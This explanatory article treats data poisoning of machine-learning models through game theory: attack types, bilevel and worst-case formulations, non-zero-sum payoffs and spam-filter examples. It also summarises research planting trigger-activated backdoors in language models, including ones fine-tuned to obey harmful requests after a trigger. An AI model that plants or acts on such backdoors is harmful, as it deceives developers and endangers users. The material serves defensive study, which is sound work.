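# Data poisoning when attacker and defender are not pure opponents

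## Data poisoning and the game theory needed to study it

Data poisoning means adding, altering or relabelling training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. The first known attack, in 2006, misled software that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and the large language models behind chatbots. Much of the theory treats the attacker as a pure opponent, who wants the model to do as badly as possible and gains whatever its owner loses. Many attackers have other goals. For example, a spammer wants a particular batch of mail to reach inboxes and would be worse off if the mail service collapsed, while a loan applicant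 wants one approval. Describing such attackers precisely requires terms from computer security and from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### How training data shapes a model

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple spam filter has one parameter per word, a weight that makes messages containing that word more or less likely to be classified as spam. The developer collects examples with the right answers (labels) and chooses a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from its label. An algorithm then searches for the parameters with the smallest average loss over the examples. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a price, the usual loss is the squared error, which is the difference between the prediction and the label, multiplied by itself.

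Every example adds one term to that average, and the algorithm has no built-in way to distinguish honest terms from planted ones. For example, a model with a single parameter might predict the same number for everybody. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the labels. Nine honest records labeled 10 give a prediction of 10. If an attacker adds a tenth record labeled 110, the prediction becomes 20. A planted value z gives (90 + z)/10, so the attacker can not only make the prediction worse but set it to any number m, by planting 10m − 90. The arithmetic is harder for larger models, but Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that one planted point can sometimes change even those models arbitrarily if the developer trains on all incoming data.

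An attacker may need only a user account to get data into the training set. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) distinguishes attackers who send corrupted samples directly to a chatbot or spam filter from those who leave them on the web and wait for someone to collect them. The poisoning budget is the share or number of training examples that an attacker controls.

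Few poisoning incidents have been documented, since the attacker needs some control over the training process. Vassilev and colleagues list three. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it picked up offensive language from users in less than 24 hours of conversation. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter to let other malicious mail through. And someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that pools malware samples, which led it to misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from whatever data they received. The Gmail and VirusTotal attackers, at least, seem to have wanted a fairly specific result.

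### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks

NIST classifies poisoning attacks largely by the attacker's goal, using a scheme that draws on the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022).

An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, aims to lower a model's accuracy as much as possible, no matter which inputs are affected. For example, an attacker can send spam full of words common in ordinary mail, such as "meeting", "thanks" and "Tuesday". When users mark these messages as spam, the filter learns to treat those words as warning signs and starts to block genuine mail, until the owner switches it off. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless in this way while controlling only 1% of its training messages.

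A targeted attack aims at a chosen behaviour, such as one wrong prediction, while the rest stays normal. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the lender's training data so that the resulting model approves that one application. An attack can require very few changes. In a collection of handwritten digits, the paper's software found a 0 that a classifier could read as a 4 after someone changed the labels of two training images out of thousands. The software counts the fewest changes needed for some linear classifier (one that adds up weighted features and checks the sign) to fit the altered labels and give the wanted answer, so an attacker facing a particular training procedure may need more. Nelson and colleagues also ran a targeted version of their spam attack, which kept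 particular emails from reaching the victim.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. For example, an attacker could target the face-recognition camera on an office door by adding photographs of various people in a certain pair of sunglasses to its training set, all labelled as the director. Anybody wearing those sunglasses could then walk in. Researchers have poisoned face recognition using objects such as sunglasses and earrings.

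The same thing works on language models, and it takes less poisoned data than researchers had assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text without it, although the largest had seen more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. A hundred documents were not enough. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current commercial model, so 250 documents may not be enough for other behaviours or larger models. When the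 team fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

An attacker's aim also affects whether the developer notices the attack. An indiscriminate attack lowers overall accuracy, so ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal it. A successful targeted or backdoor attack can leave measured accuracy unchanged, and Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

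### Evasion

Evasion means altering the inputs to a finished model, whereas poisoning alters its training data, though the same person may well do both. For example, a spammer misspells "lottery", or a vandal puts stickers on a road sign so that a vision system misreads it. US prosecutors said a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Backdoor attacks combine poisoning and evasion, since the attacker needs access first to the training data and then to the input, to add the trigger.

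An evader attacks an existing model and can often try inputs until one works, while a poisoner acts before training and has to predict how the data will affect the model. Evasion generally changes the answer on the altered input, whereas poisoning changes the model for everyone who uses it. Success rates for one therefore don't carry over to the other, but evidence about what attackers want and how much effort they will make carries over better. In one study of a commercial phishing-page detector, researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had doctored. These attackers used cropping, masking and blurring, and none used the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

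### A spam-filter game

Game theory describes a situation like this by listing each side's options and assigning each player a payoff for every combination. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. Suppose a mail provider retrains its filter every week on messages that users report. It can train on every report or screen the reports first, which lowers its payoff by 2 because screening takes staff time and discards some honest reports. A spammer can poison the reports or stay out. Poison that gets through lowers the provider's payoff by 8 and raises the spammer's by 6. Poison that the screening catches lowers the spammer's payoff by 2 for the wasted effort. In each cell, the provider's payoff comes first.

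| | Spammer stays out | Spammer poisons |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider trains on every report** | 10, 0 | 2, 6 |
| **Provider screens first** | 8, 0 | 8, −2 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If the provider trains on everything, the spammer's best response is to poison (6 beats 0). If the spammer poisons, the provider's best response is to screen (8 beats 2). If the provider screens, the spammer does better to stay out, and if the spammer stays out, the provider does better to train on everything and save the cost of screening. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player can always gain by switching.

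The game has a stable outcome if the players can randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. Suppose that each week the provider screens with probability ¾ and the spammer poisons with probability ¼. The spammer then expects ¼ × 6 − ¾ × 2 = 0 from poisoning, the same as from staying out. The provider expects ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 = 8 from training on everything, the same as from screening. Neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, which is what makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

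So far, the provider and the spammer have each chosen without seeing the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist who described it in 1934, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. Suppose the provider credibly announces that it will screen in 80% of weeks, picked at random. Poisoning would then earn the spammer 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4 on average, so the spammer stays out. The provider averages 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4, compared with 8 at the Nash equilibrium.

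However, the 8.4 depends on a belief about the spammer's motives. A vandal who enjoys wrecking filters and doesn't mind the wasted effort would poison anyway, and the provider would average 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. A provider that doesn't want to rely on assumptions about motives can play its maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result. Here that means screening every week, which guarantees 8, whereas any week without screening could yield only 2.

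The provider needed only its own payoffs to find the maximin strategy. In a zero-sum game, where the players' payoffs always add up to zero, it would lose nothing by being this cautious. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in finite zero-sum games with mixed strategies allowed, the best payoff a player can guarantee equals its payoff at equilibrium, so knowing more about the opponent's motives would not improve it. The spam game is general-sum. Its payoffs add up to 10 in one cell and 6 in another, and both players prefer the top left cell to the bottom right one.

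### Poisoning as a bilevel problem

The table skips over the hardest part of the attacker's job, which is choosing the data. The attacker cares about how the trained model behaves but can touch only what goes into training. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another inside it: the attacker picks data, knowing that training will then fit a model to it. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, write it in a form that covers most of the cases above. In slightly simplified notation:

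$$\max_{D_p}\; A(D_{\text{target}},\, w^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{*} \in \arg\min_{w}\; L(D_c \cup D_p,\, w)$$

The right-hand side describes training, which takes the clean data D_c and the poisoned data D_p and returns the parameters w* with the lowest training loss L. The left-hand side describes the attacker's problem, which is to find the D_p within the budget that maximizes A, the attacker's success on a set of inputs D_target. The attack is indiscriminate if D_target is a representative sample of ordinary inputs and A is the model's error on them. If D_target is a single loan application, for example, the attack is targeted, and A has to reflect the answer the applicant wants from the model.

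In the ten-record example, the inner problem has a simple solution, w* = (90 + z)/10, which the attacker can solve for the right z. Real models have no such formula. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the usual method, which is to train until the inner problem converges, use the resulting model to improve the poisoned data, and repeat. To improve the data, the attacker must know how much the trained parameters would shift if one planted example changed slightly. In the ten-record example, w* shifts by one tenth of the change in z. For a neural network with millions of parameters, even approximating the shift takes a lot of computation, and calculating it exactly generally requires knowing the model and the clean data.

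Lu and colleagues observe that the bilevel problem is a Stackelberg game, with the attacker as leader and the training process as follower. They also consider the reverse order, in which the defender moves first, and find that the order affects the results considerably. They call the bilevel game "non-zero-sum" even when the attacker wants only to cause errors, because the two sides compute their losses on different data. Training minimises loss on the clean and poisoned examples together, while the attacker maximises loss on clean examples held back from training. The term can mislead, because this difference doesn't give the two sides a shared interest. The developer would like to minimise loss on the held-back examples too, but doesn't know which training examples to leave out.

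### The worst-case model

In the standard worst-case model, the attacker and defender have opposed interests. Steinhardt and colleagues describe a game in which the attacker sees n clean data points and adds εn poisoned ones, so ε = 0.03 means three poisoned points for every hundred clean ones. The defender then trains on all the data. The defender tries to minimize the test loss, which is the average loss on new data from the clean source, while the attacker tries to maximize it. They also assume the attacker knows the defender's full algorithm, following the old security principle that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy.

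With no filtering the defender is lost, so the defender first discards every point outside a feasible set F, for example every point too far from the centre of its class. The question is then how bad things can get over every possible choice of poisoned points. Steinhardt and colleagues replace the test loss with something they can calculate:

$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq F}\; \min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,y)\, \in\, D_c \cup D_p} \ell(w; x, y)$$

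Here ℓ is the loss on a single example with input x and label y. Losses are never negative, so including the poisoned points cannot lower the total, which makes M an approximate upper bound. The bound holds only if the training loss on clean data is close to the test loss and the filter does not remove clean points that matter.

M is still awkward to compute, because the attacker could arrange the εn points in endless ways. The way round this is to let the defender fix the model first. Against a fixed model the attacker has no reason to spread out: the worst attack puts all the poisoned points at the single place in F where the loss is highest. For any model w this gives

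$$M \;\le\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,y)\, \in\, D_c} \ell(w; x, y) \;+\; \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\, \in\, F} \ell(w; x, y).$$

An algorithm then alternates between finding the worst point for the current model and adjusting the model to reduce that point's effect. The adjustments yield a ceiling on the damage, and the worst points together form an actual attack. When the loss is convex, meaning that its surface has a single valley, the gap between the ceiling and the damage from this attack shrinks as the data set grows. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the ceiling doesn't apply to them.

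How much protection this gives depends heavily on the data. Steinhardt and colleagues first tried an idealised filter that knows the true centre of each class. On two image tasks, telling handwritten ones from sevens and dogs from fish, no attack they ran pushed the error above 4%, even with ε at 0.3, and the certified ceilings were 7% and 10%. On the task of sorting IMDB film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, 3% of poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. A review has tens of thousands of possible words, most of them irrelevant, which leaves the attacker a lot of room inside F. A realistic filter has to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. With such a filter and ε at 0.3, the attack shifted the estimated centres and raised the error on ones and sevens from 1% to 40%.

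Lu and colleagues object to using this max-min formula to design attacks, because a high M may partly reflect the model's errors on the poisoned data itself, which harm nobody. The formula can still serve as an upper bound on the damage, since an upper bound can be an overestimate.

Assuming a pure opponent gives the developer a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker's motive. Suppose a developer knows that no choice of εn points can push the average test loss above some level. A vandal, a spammer, a rival firm and a careless contributor with no motive at all must all pick from those choices, so the level holds for each of them. The developer doesn't have to guess anyone's payoffs, just as the mail provider could work out its certain 8 from its own numbers alone. A defence built around plausible goals loses that generality. However, computing the guarantee requires clean data, so Steinhardt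 and colleagues offer it as a way to compare defences at the design stage and make no promise about a system in use. The guarantee also covers only the average loss, so even with a 7% ceiling on errors between ones and sevens, an attacker could still get one chosen image misread every time.

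## What it means for the two sides not to be pure opponents

Two players are pure opponents if they rank all possible outcomes in opposite order. Whenever one prefers X to Y, the other prefers Y to X, and whenever one is indifferent between them, so is the other. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, define such games by a condition equivalent to

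$$u_1(X) > u_1(Y) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad u_2(X) < u_2(Y).$$

Here u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs, and X and Y are any two outcomes, each the result of a pair of strategies.

Two players aren't pure opponents if they rank even one pair of outcomes the same way. In the spam-filter game, the provider and the spammer both prefer a quiet week without screening (10, 0) to a week in which screening catches an attack (8, −2). Players also aren't pure opponents if one of them prefers one outcome to another and the other is indifferent between the two. When the provider screens, it gets 8 whether or not the spammer attacks, but the spammer would rather save the effort.

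Pure opponents rank everything in opposite order, but their payoffs don't have to add up to zero. A vandal who gets one unit of satisfaction from every thousand dollars of damage gains much less than the victim loses, yet the two are still pure opponents. Khan and colleagues prove that any such game becomes zero-sum once the payoffs are rescaled, because one player's payoff always equals a constant minus a positive multiple of the other's. Game theorists had relied on this result since the 1950s, although the first proof came only in 2009.

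The proof requires the opposite ranking to hold for gambles as well as for certain outcomes. Suppose a spammer facing an unscreened filter can send no poison, a little or a lot. The provider's payoffs are 10, 6 and 0, and the spammer's are 0, 7 and 10. They rank the three outcomes in opposite order, but both prefer a little poison to a coin toss between none and a lot, which would give each of them 5 on average. They would be pure opponents only if the spammer's payoff from a little poison were 4 instead of 7. The provider is indifferent between a little poison and a gamble with a 60% chance of none and a 40% chance of a lot, so the spammer would have to be indifferent too, and that gamble gives the spammer 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average.

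Almost any realistic detail therefore breaks pure opposition, but it matters more whether that detail changes what the players do. Researchers call a game "non-zero-sum" for at least three reasons, which have very different consequences: the attacker has a goal of its own, the players incur penalties for their own actions, or training minimises loss on one set of data while the attacker tries to raise loss on another.

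### Attackers with their own goals

*Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) models an attacker who alters the inputs to several trained models at once. The attacker wants each prediction to be close to a chosen target, while each developer wants it close to the true value, and both sides measure their misses by squared error. Suppose a house's true price is 100 and the attacker wants the model to predict 120. Between 100 and 120, the two sides want the prediction to move in opposite directions. Outside that range, both want it to move back toward the range, so both prefer a prediction of 120 to one of 150. The same can be true of poisoning, since an attacker who plants a record to move an average from 10 to 20 doesn't want it to reach 200.

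An attacker may even be indifferent to the harm. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) includes a test example, simplified here to one dimension, in which the defender picks a number α and the attacker sees it before picking a number β. The attacker's payoff is −3(β − α)², so it copies α. The defender's payoff is −(7α + β²). Knowing that β will equal α, the defender does best with α = −3.5, for a payoff of 12.25. With goals like these, the order of moves can decide whether the game has a solution. If the attacker had to choose without seeing α, the defender could always gain by lowering α further, so the game would have no equilibrium.

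### Why costs change less than they seem to

Attackers spend time and money, and defenders pay for screening and false alarms. Let r(a, d) be what the attacker gains and the defender loses when attack a meets defence d. If each side also pays a cost that depends only on its own action, the payoffs are

$$u_A = r(a,d) - c_A(a), \qquad u_D = -r(a,d) - c_D(d).$$

The sum of these payoffs is −c_A(a) − c_D(d), which varies with the actions, so the game is not zero-sum. Now add to each player's payoff the cost that the other player pays:

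$$v_A = r(a,d) - c_A(a) + c_D(d), \qquad v_D = -r(a,d) - c_D(d) + c_A(a).$$

These add up to zero for every a and d. The change also leaves every best response as it was. For a fixed defence d, the attacker compares one attack a with another attack a′, and the added term c_D(d) cancels:

$$v_A(a,d) - v_A(a',d) = u_A(a,d) - u_A(a',d).$$

If the defender randomises, the attacker receives the average of c_D, which the attacker's choice still cannot affect. The same argument applies to the defender. Since a Nash equilibrium is a pair of mutual best responses, the original game and the zero-sum game have the same equilibria. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) calls games with this property zero-sum equivalent.

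The spam-filter game is one of them. Poison that gets through transfers 8 from the provider to the spammer, an attack costs the spammer 2 in effort, screening costs the provider 2, and the provider has a fixed income of 10. Adding the other side's cost to each payoff gives this table, again with the provider's payoff first:

| | Spammer stays out | Spammer poisons |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider trains on every report** | 10, 0 | 4, 6 |
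| **Provider screens first** | 8, 2 | 10, 0 |

The payoffs in every cell now add up to 10, and subtracting the provider's fixed income makes the sum zero. The equilibrium is the same as before, with the provider screening in three weeks out of four and the spammer poisoning in one out of four. Converting a game to zero-sum form also helps with larger games. Linear programming solves finite two-player zero-sum games efficiently, whereas nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding the equilibria of two-player games in general, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) note in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*.

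They also warn that adding such terms can change equilibrium payoffs, maximin strategies and the payoffs those strategies guarantee. In one of their examples, each player has three actions, and the added terms are −1 or 1 depending on the opponent's action. The equilibrium and its payoff of 29 stay the same, but the payoff the safest action guarantees rises from 28 to 29.

In the adjusted spam game, screening in 75% of weeks earns the provider 8.5 on average whatever the spammer does, so the equilibrium strategy is also the maximin strategy. In the real game, the same policy averages only 6.5 against a spammer who always poisons, and the maximin strategy is to screen every week. The results differ because the adjusted payoffs credit the provider with 2 whenever the spammer attacks, which a real provider doesn't receive.

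The two games also differ in whether the provider gains by announcing its policy first. A public commitment to screen in 80% of weeks keeps the spammer out and earns the provider 8.4 in either game. That is more than its equilibrium payoff of 8 in the real game, but less than the 8.5 it gets in the adjusted game, because a player in a zero-sum game cannot improve on its equilibrium payoff by committing first. An analyst who solved only the zero-sum version would correctly predict how the two sides play when they move simultaneously, but would miss the benefit of deterrence.

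The proof can fail when a cost depends on both players' actions. A prison sentence, for example, falls on an attacker only if the defender catches them. If the defender gains as much from the sentence as the attacker loses, its cost can be included in r and the proof still holds. If the sentence hurts the attacker without helping the defender, the game may no longer be equivalent to a zero-sum one.

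### From adversarial classification to prediction games

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described an early game of this kind, in which a malicious agent changes its behaviour to confuse a classifier and the classifier adjusts in response. The paper worked out best responses in which each side adapts only once, and did not compute an equilibrium. Several later models assumed a worst-case attacker who could change only a limited amount of data.

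*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gives the two sides separate cost functions that are "not necessarily antagonistic". It identifies conditions under which such a game has a single Nash equilibrium and derives algorithms to find it. Uniqueness matters to a developer who plans to train the equilibrium model, because if there are several equilibria, each side might prepare for a different one. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gives a fuller treatment, using the example of a spam sender who designs message templates to get as many messages as possible past the filter.

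*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) argued that existing defences against poisoning performed worse than necessary. Some ignored the attacker's ability to adapt, while others were too pessimistic because they assumed a zero-sum game, in which attacker and defender have opposite objectives.

In one game-theoretic model, the defender faces an attacker with some probability and an ordinary user otherwise. The attacker keeps the reward from its attack even if it is detected, but is penalised for being caught. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also loses from false alarms. At equilibrium, the defender needs only classifiers that flag every behaviour worth more than some threshold to an attacker, and it generally has to pick the threshold at random. The attacker chooses only among the most rewarding attacks and imitates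 ordinary users within that set. The form of the classifier therefore depends on the attacker's goal, whereas a standard method such as logistic regression fixes the form in advance.

However, the false-alarm cost is additive because it depends only on the defender's choice of classifier. Dritsoula and colleagues show that their game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game and use linear programming to solve it. Their criticism therefore applies more to models that leave out false alarms than to zero-sum methods. The attacker in their game has no separate cost for acting, so the conversion leaves the defender's payoffs unchanged. As a result, the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees at least its equilibrium payoff against any attacker, a guarantee that the mail provider lacks.

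The paper describes the game as "almost zero-sum" and applies that description to malicious apps, which earn money before anyone removes them. It excludes spam, because a blocked message earns its sender nothing. The threshold result doesn't cover spam, but the equivalence proof still would if the provider lost exactly what the spammer gained.

Two years later, Yasodharan and Loiseau, in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, studied an attacker who chooses a probability distribution, from which the defender sees a series of samples. The attacker's payoff is the chance of going undetected minus the cost of the chosen distribution. The defender incurs costs for missed attacks and false alarms. The attacker's cost depends only on the distribution and the false-alarm cost only on the detection rule, so the equivalence proof applies. The players can therefore combine strategies from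 different equilibria and still be at an equilibrium, as in a zero-sum game, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the game can't inherit "any of the nice properties of zero-sum games". Computing an equilibrium may still be hard, because both sides have infinitely many options.

Pessimism doesn't always leave a player worse off either. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a game in which two maximin players get 6.125 each, while two players at the only Nash equilibrium get 5.75 each. This result requires both sides to be cautious, and a defender can't count on an attacker to be cautious.

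### When training loss and test loss differ

Lu and colleagues call the bilevel game non-zero-sum, although it involves neither costs nor a special goal, and the attacker and the developer want opposite things. The label fits only if the training algorithm's loss counts as the developer's payoff. In that case, a model that fits the poisoned training set better but does worse on new data scores higher for both sides, even though no developer would actually welcome it. The test for pure opposition is therefore informative only if the payoffs describe what people want.

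The difference still matters a great deal for building an attack. In the simpler, zero-sum version, the attacker maximises training loss, as in the max-min formula of the worst-case model, so errors on the planted data count too. In the ten-record example, where a planted 110 moves the prediction to 20, the planted record accounts for 8,100 of the total squared error of 9,000. The problem is greater with a flexible model. If an attacker plants two copies of an image unlike any honest one and labels them differently, the model must be wrong about at least one copy. The training loss therefore rises, but predictions for honest images may hardly change.

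Lu and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 3% poison. Their attack uses a neural network to generate thousands of correctly labeled poisoned images at once. Each update to this network accounts for how retraining on the new images will shift the model. The table gives the fall in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Target model | Clean accuracy | Fall when attacking held-out loss | Fall when attacking training loss |
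|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 0.02 |
| Three-layer neural network | 98.04% | 1.50 | −0.03 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 | −0.42 |

Negative numbers mean the poisoned model did better than the clean one. The zero-sum version was useless as an attack, and even the non-zero-sum version did only modest harm for its budget. The latter did more harm on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where it reduced a larger network's accuracy by 5.54 points. Letting the defender move first weakened the attack on every MNIST model, reducing the convolutional network's loss of accuracy from 1.11 points to 0.47.

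Lu and colleagues accept the zero-sum version for unlearnable data, which people alter so that nobody can train a useful model on it. Here the alterations cover the whole training set, so there is no clean part on which the model could do well while the total loss stays high. With every CIFAR-10 training image altered, the accuracy of the larger network fell from 94.95% to 16.65%. With 80% altered, it was still 85.77%, so the method depends heavily on full coverage. The simplification also greatly reduced computation time, with the fully altered set taking 1.8 hours to produce, compared with 162 hours for the poisoning attack on the same network.

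Training loss is only a rough proxy even here. An older method pushes it in the opposite direction by making the altered images as easy as possible to fit, so that the model learns a false shortcut instead of the real features. This method still reduced accuracy to 19.93%.

### A vandal, a spammer and a rival firm

A vandal who wants the filter to make as many errors as possible, and doesn't mind the effort, is a pure opponent of a provider who cares only about errors. If the provider also has to pay for screening, this is no longer strictly true, because the provider would rather not screen in a quiet week and the vandal doesn't care whether it does. But the screening cost is additive, and in the spam-filter game the provider's equilibrium strategy against such a vandal is to screen every week, which is also its maximin strategy, so the provider loses nothing by treating the vandal as a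 pure opponent.

A spammer differs from a vandal in a way that no additive cost can represent. Suppose the spammer can either poison the data narrowly, so that one batch of mail gets through, or poison it broadly and wreck the filter. A wrecked filter drives users away, which hurts the spammer's business too. Suppose also that one batch of spam harms the provider less than screening would cost.

| | Spammer stays out | Narrow poison | Broad poison |
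|---|---|---|---|
| **Provider trains on every report** | 10, 0 | 9, 6 | 2, 1 |
| **Provider screens first** | 8, 0 | 8, −2 | 8, −2 |

Switching from narrow to broad poison lowers both sides' payoffs if the provider trains on everything, but lowers neither if the provider screens. A penalty that depended only on the spammer's action would be the same whether or not the provider screened, so it can't produce this pattern, and the game isn't equivalent to a zero-sum one. In its only Nash equilibrium, the provider trains on everything and the spammer uses narrow poison. The provider tolerates a little spam and gets 9, compared with 8 from screening every week, but training on everything gives the provider 2 if the attacker turns out to be a vandal.

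Whether a rival firm is a pure opponent depends on the market. Two firms competing for a fixed pool of 100 customers are pure opponents if they care only about customer numbers, because every customer one gains the other loses. If a poisoning scandal could shrink the pool to 60, they are no longer pure opponents, because both would rather have half of 100 than half of 60. Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that players who care only about their lead over each other turn any two-player game into a zero-sum one, with payoffs u₁ − u₂ and u₂ − u₁. This requires both firms to care only about the lead. If the rival wants a lead and the victim wants only customers, both prefer an even split of 100 to an outcome in which the victim has 30 and the rival 20. A rival that will use the trained model itself, as in joint training, also has a direct interest in its accuracy.

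## How an attacker's specific goal is written as an optimisation problem

A vandal, a spammer and a rival firm can all plan their attacks by solving the same kind of bilevel problem, in which the outer objective is a single number that measures how well the trained model meets the attacker's goal. Much of the literature uses a cost function C(w), where w stands for the model's parameters. The attacker tries to minimise C(w*), where w* stands for the parameters that training produces. This is equivalent to maximising the attacker's success, A = −C.

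The choice of C determines which inputs the attacker wants to affect and whether the attacker cares about the model's accuracy on all other inputs.

### One input or a list of inputs

Suppose a loan applicant with features x_t wants the label y_p, "approve". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, write this kind of goal as

$$C(w) = \ell(w;\, x_t,\, y_p),$$

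which is the loss the model would have on this application if "approve" were the right answer. The attacker they describe also wants every other prediction to stay the same, but the formula has no term for other predictions. Accuracy elsewhere survives mainly because the attacker alters so little data, typically 1% of the training set in their experiments. Applicants who resemble the attacker may still get a different decision.

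*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) treats the wanted label as a hard constraint and looks for the smallest change to the training data that satisfies it. Gupta and colleagues' software, which counts the label changes needed for one false prediction, solves a problem of this type. A hard constraint is closer to what a loan applicant wants than minimising the loss, because the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, while the applicant gets the same loan however narrow the approval.

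Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, let the attacker choose labels for a whole evaluation set of m inputs:

$$C(w) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(w;\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

With m = 1, this is the applicant's formula again. The list can also include ordinary inputs with their correct labels. If it contains one false approval and 99 correct decisions, the applicant and the lender want the same thing in 99 of the 100 terms, and careless poisoning would hurt them both. Ma and colleagues also describe an attacker who wants the model to be wrong on the list. This attacker uses the correct labels and negates the sum, so its interests on those inputs directly oppose the developer's. More detailed versions assign a value to each pair of true and predicted labels or, for agents that learn by acting, specify a target policy.

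### Subgroups

Some attackers want errors on a whole category of inputs, including inputs that don't exist yet. For example, someone might want a car's vision system to misread one kind of street sign. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the category by a function F, with F(x) = 1 for inputs in the subgroup and F(x) = 0 for all others. Write f(x; w) for the model's prediction and w_c for the parameters that training on clean data alone would give. Then

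$$\text{target damage} = P\big(f(x;w^{*}) \neq y \mid F(x)=1\big) - P\big(f(x;w_c) \neq y \mid F(x)=1\big),$$

$$\text{collateral damage} = P\big(f(x;w^{*}) \neq y \mid F(x)=0\big) - P\big(f(x;w_c) \neq y \mid F(x)=0\big).$$

The attacker wants high target damage on the inputs F selects and low collateral damage, which means preserving accuracy on all other inputs. The attack is targeted if F selects a single input and indiscriminate if F selects every input, since no other inputs then remain to protect. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes the intermediate cases as attacks on a distribution rather than on isolated points.

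The simplest version of the attack needs no optimisation. The attacker collects data similar to the developer's, takes examples from the subgroup, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. Collateral damage stays low if the model can tell the subgroup apart from other inputs. On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues planted 126 images, about 0.5% of the training set, and the model then misclassified 74% of one subgroup. Its accuracy on other images was similar to that of a model trained without the planted images.

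That subgroup was easy to attack, however. In an experiment on census data, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, the team planted as many false records as the targeted subgroup had real ones. The error rate rose by 47 percentage points in the worst-affected subgroup but by only 15 points on average across the ten worst-affected. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that subgroups in the same dataset vary widely in susceptibility even to stronger attacks, which can change features as well as labels. An attacker willing to harm any subgroup can pick a vulnerable one, but an attacker targeting a particular group may need far more poisoned data.

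### Triggers and target models

For a backdoor, let T(x) be the input x with the trigger added. The attacker's problem is then

$$\min_{D_p}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w^{*};\, T(x),\, y_p)\big] \quad \text{with} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w^{*};\, x,\, y)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w_c;\, x,\, y)\big]$$

The condition on the right covers all natural inputs, so the attacker wants to preserve the same accuracy that the developer measures. Sometimes the attacker has to preserve it. Cinà and colleagues consider a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model and then checks the model's accuracy. If the firm is malicious, ordinary indiscriminate poisoning is useless to it, because the customer would reject the inaccurate model. The firm would have to harm something the customer doesn't check, as in "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower to answer instead of less accurate.

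The attacker may also have a complete set of parameters w† in mind and want training to produce something close to it:

$$C(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert w - w^{\dagger} \rVert^{2}$$

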